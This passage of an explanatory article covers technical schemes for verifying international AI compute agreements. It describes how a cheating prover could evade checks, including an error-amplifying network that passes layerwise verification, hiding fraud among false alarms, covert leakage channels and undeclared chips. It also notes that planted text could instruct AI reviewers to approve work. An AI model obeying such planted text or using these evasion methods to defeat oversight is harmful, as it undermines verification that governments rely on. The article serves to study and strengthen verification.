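| Does the prover have other data centres? | Nothing in this system |

A hidden radio transmitter or a signal on a power line could carry data past a tap. Cankaya considers it realistic to reduce such leaks to below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, leaking a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years, but nearly two million words of text could still get through every day.

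In the memory challenges, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces under a tight deadline. A machine that has used the space for something else has to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Reading its own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. The requests can be public too, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Filling only the fast memory also interrupts normal work for tens of minutes, and including the disks extends that to hours.

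The system suits finished models better than training. A few hundred chips running a finished model exchange mostly text with the outside, which a tap can easily handle. A training run may occupy a whole data centre, and its machines constantly send each other huge tables of numbers. The inspectors would have to treat the entire data centre as one unit or tap its much faster internal cables. In the discussion under the draft's version on the forum LessWrong, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and auditing them after training until methods for verifying training are ready.

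### Machines that nobody declared

A year earlier, *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, outlined a similar scheme. Devices on the network again commit to all traffic, but the checks take place in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, so the prover's data has to leave its site in encrypted form. In a second version, the commitments come from security features already built into some AI chips.

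The report concludes that states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. New devices outside the chips might take only months to develop, while new features inside the chips would take years to spread. It expects verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years.

Neither scheme can detect a secret data centre. Harack and colleagues leave that to satellite images, intelligence work and other methods that don't need the other side's cooperation. When a reader raised the problem with Cankaya, he agreed that it was very important but said it was out of scope and that its solutions were more political than technical.

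The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the typical error in past intelligence estimates of hidden military equipment at about 15%, and says outsiders would be unlikely to notice if China diverted 5% of its computing power to secret sites. If a country had a million AI chips, 5% would be 50,000. The forbidden month-long run in the earlier example used 3,800 chips. The hidden chips could therefore carry out 13 such runs at once, and a random draw from the other 950,000 chips would never select them.

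### Could such a system be ready soon?

This question became more pressing in 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and rely on network taps and replays to check that both sides comply.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* assesses which measures for ensuring that chips run finished models, and don't train new ones, could be secure after one year of preparation. It expresses confidence in removing the fast cables between racks of servers and limiting how much data each rack can send. It rates replaying outputs as probably feasible and regular memory wipes as perhaps impractical. It also rates showing that declared work accounts for nearly all of a machine's computing or memory as probably feasible, although nobody had demonstrated a robust version. The essay originally concluded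 that existing prototypes would hardly slow training and that it was unclear whether better ones could be ready quickly. Its author later became more optimistic and added that the stronger measures were feasible at short notice, with some prototypes likely within months.

Progress on the hardware has been slow. *Fides*, which presents an open-source software version of such a tap, reports that the engineering firm Amodo Design graded 17 areas of work the approach needs, and most had not started or were not on track.

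A critic on LessWrong argued that exact replay demands much more than Cankaya's draft implies, because every library, compiler and custom program has to behave repeatably, and the replay won't match if even one doesn't. If this made monitored machines slow and expensive, developers would have a reason to move even honest work elsewhere. Cankaya replied that software for running models usually gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for finished models but not for training.

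Supporters acknowledge that the system is unfinished. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* notes that the United States made nuclear weapons deals with Russia for decades without trusting it, but adds that many pieces of Cankaya's proposal still need extensive work. The think tank IFP wants the US government and industry to form a consortium that would set up test facilities and build a fully verifiable data centre. Nobody has yet built the complete system, so such a test would also help settle the argument over repeatability.

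### Genuine data with a false label

Even a complete record can mislead if the trainer describes its data falsely. A replay shows that certain files produced certain weights, but not that a file labelled "licensed textbooks" contains licensed textbooks, or that patients agreed to the use of their medical records.

Opening random files helps if an inspector can recognise a false label by reading the file. If 1% of the files have false labels, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them 95% of the time. If the inspector recognises only one false label in ten, the sample must be about 3,000 files to give the same chance of noticing one. But an inspector can't tell from the text of a medical record whether the patient gave consent, so opening more files won't help. The verifier needs outside evidence, such as a signed licence or confirmation from the hospital.

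The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the origin of training data among the things inspectors can check now or in the near future. Commitments can help by showing which files the trainer used and that it hasn't changed them since, but someone else still has to vouch for where the files came from. This matters especially if the trainer has hidden machines. It could use them to run a forbidden model and add that model's answers to the declared data as ordinary text, and the replay would still match perfectly.

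Cankaya expects AI programs to do much of the reading in the sealed room, since people could not keep up with millions of jobs a day. These programs can misjudge what they read, and a dishonest prover could plant text instructing them to approve it. He also lists detecting hidden backdoors as an open problem.

### Errors that pass every check

As the earlier example of small deviations in 1,000 stretches showed, permitted rounding errors can add up. They can also multiply.

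Suppose a verifier recomputes each layer of a neural network from the recorded output of the layer before and accepts small differences. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) analyzes this check for a common type of network, in which each hidden layer replaces negative numbers with zero. It proves that for any such network, a prover can build another that gives exactly the same answers when run correctly. When running the new network, however, the prover can introduce errors small enough to pass the check at every layer and still produce any final output within the normal range.

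The new network carries a few spare numbers from layer to layer. In an honest run, they are always zero. Each middle layer multiplies them by $g$, and the last layer multiplies them by $M$ and adds them to the output or subtracts them from it. If the network has $k$ layers, the tolerance is $\delta$ and outputs range from $-R$ to $R$, the prover needs

$$M=\frac{2R}{\delta\,g^{k-2}}.$$

In Zamir's example, a network with 20 layers has outputs between −20 and 20, the tolerance is 0.001, and each middle layer doubles the spare numbers. This gives $M=40/(0.001\times2^{18})$, or about 0.15, an ordinary size for a weight. The prover writes 0.001 instead of zero in the first layer. After 18 doublings, the number grows to about 262, and the last layer multiplies it by $M$ to get 40, enough to move an output from −20 to 20. Only the first layer contains an error, and that error is within the tolerance.

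A random challenge can't expose this, because even a verifier that checks all 20 layers accepts. Testing the network's behaviour beforehand doesn't help either, since the spare numbers stay at zero. An ordinary network may not amplify errors like this, but Zamir points out that the prover usually builds the network itself and has a strong incentive to include such a weakness.

The verifier can avoid the problem by requiring an exact match at every layer. It can also run the whole network itself from the original input, which keeps the spare numbers at zero, and compare only the final outputs. Zamir's theorem is about running a model, but every training step includes such a run, so a verifier that checks training layer by layer faces the same risk.

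As in Suliman and colleagues' tests, the number format matters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measures how much a prover has to alter a model's intermediate numbers to change its output. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, some successful changes were small enough to pass as honest rounding. With 32-bit numbers, even the smallest successful change was orders of magnitude larger than honest errors, so a verifier could tell them apart.

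### A fault or a lie?

A failed check doesn't show why it failed. The prover may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, or the checking software may have handled an unusual case incorrectly. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheating prover can dismiss every failure as a malfunction. But if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation, the treaty will soon collapse.

Suppose the verifier replays 3,000 jobs a day, and one honest job in 10,000 fails for technical reasons. That makes about nine false alarms a month. If the prover also falsifies one job in 10,000, the verifier would see about 18 failures a month. It would probably suspect something, but it couldn't tell which failures were deliberate. If the prover falsifies only one job in 100,000, it adds about one failure a month, which nobody would notice. On a large fleet of chips that handles 17 billion requests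 a day, that lower rate would mean 170,000 false jobs a day.

In Cankaya's draft, the prover fails outright if it can't produce the traffic behind a hash or produces traffic that doesn't match, like a prover that refuses to open an item in cut-and-choose. If the traffic matches but the replay gives a different result, the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the computers in the sealed room disagree, and no result leaves the room in the meantime.

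The two sides have to agree on how to handle failures before the first one occurs. Cankaya wants them to run trials to learn what typical false alarms look like, and to settle in advance how much more the prover must disclose at each stage of an investigation. Repeating the replay would be a sensible first stage. If only one computer in the room gets a different result, that computer is probably at fault. If all of them get results that don't match the record, the problem is in the record or in the settings that the prover declared. The prover could then have a fixed time to explain, without being allowed to replace its commitment.

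The investigation is supposed to end with a finding of either technical error or malice, but Cankaya leaves open how to decide between them and calls the question partly political. The critic on LessWrong considers this the weakest part of the proposal, because a patient cheat could hide among the false alarms until the verifier learns to ignore them. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* makes the related argument that the weakest part of *AI 2040* is people's conduct, not technology.

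### Public questions about private data

The verifier can publish which hashes it wants to check without revealing the data behind them to anyone outside the sealed room. Unlike the challenge, the prover's weights and training data have to stay private long after the commitment, perhaps for years, because a competitor could profit from them.

A sealed room keeps the data private only if the prover can trust what comes out of it. Some of the computers inside belong to the verifier, and they handle the prover's most valuable secrets. The prover therefore recomputes every result before it leaves the room and sends it through its own equipment to remove any message hidden in the timing or the light signal. The verifier's computer gets a copy of the forwarded result to check that the prover hasn't changed it.

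The verifier's computer can still leak one bit of information to the verifier by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which blocks a result. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on how many such faults they will tolerate, but warns that even a few leaked bits could matter in this room. A room at every site also gives the prover many places to guard. A neutral data centre would be only one place to guard, but the prover would have to send its secrets there. Relying on the chips' own security features would remove the need for a room, but rival governments would have to trust the chipmakers.

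With zero-knowledge proofs, the prover runs the check itself and the verifier's computers never touch the data. Cankaya thinks these proofs could replace the sealed room once they become efficient enough. His example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day with a model of 13 billion weights. With current methods, one proof takes a chip about 13 minutes, so 100 chips could produce around 11,000 a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. That could still be almost 4.8 million requests. For a model 100 times as large, he estimates that the same number of proofs would take ten times as many chips.

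These proofs reduce the need to trust guards and hardware, but both sides have to trust the proof software, which can contain errors like those OtterSec found. Most systems also reveal the model's design, though not its weights. A verifier that can't look at the data or weights can test only what it can express as a program, so it can't spot a mislabeled file or hollow weights by inspecting them.
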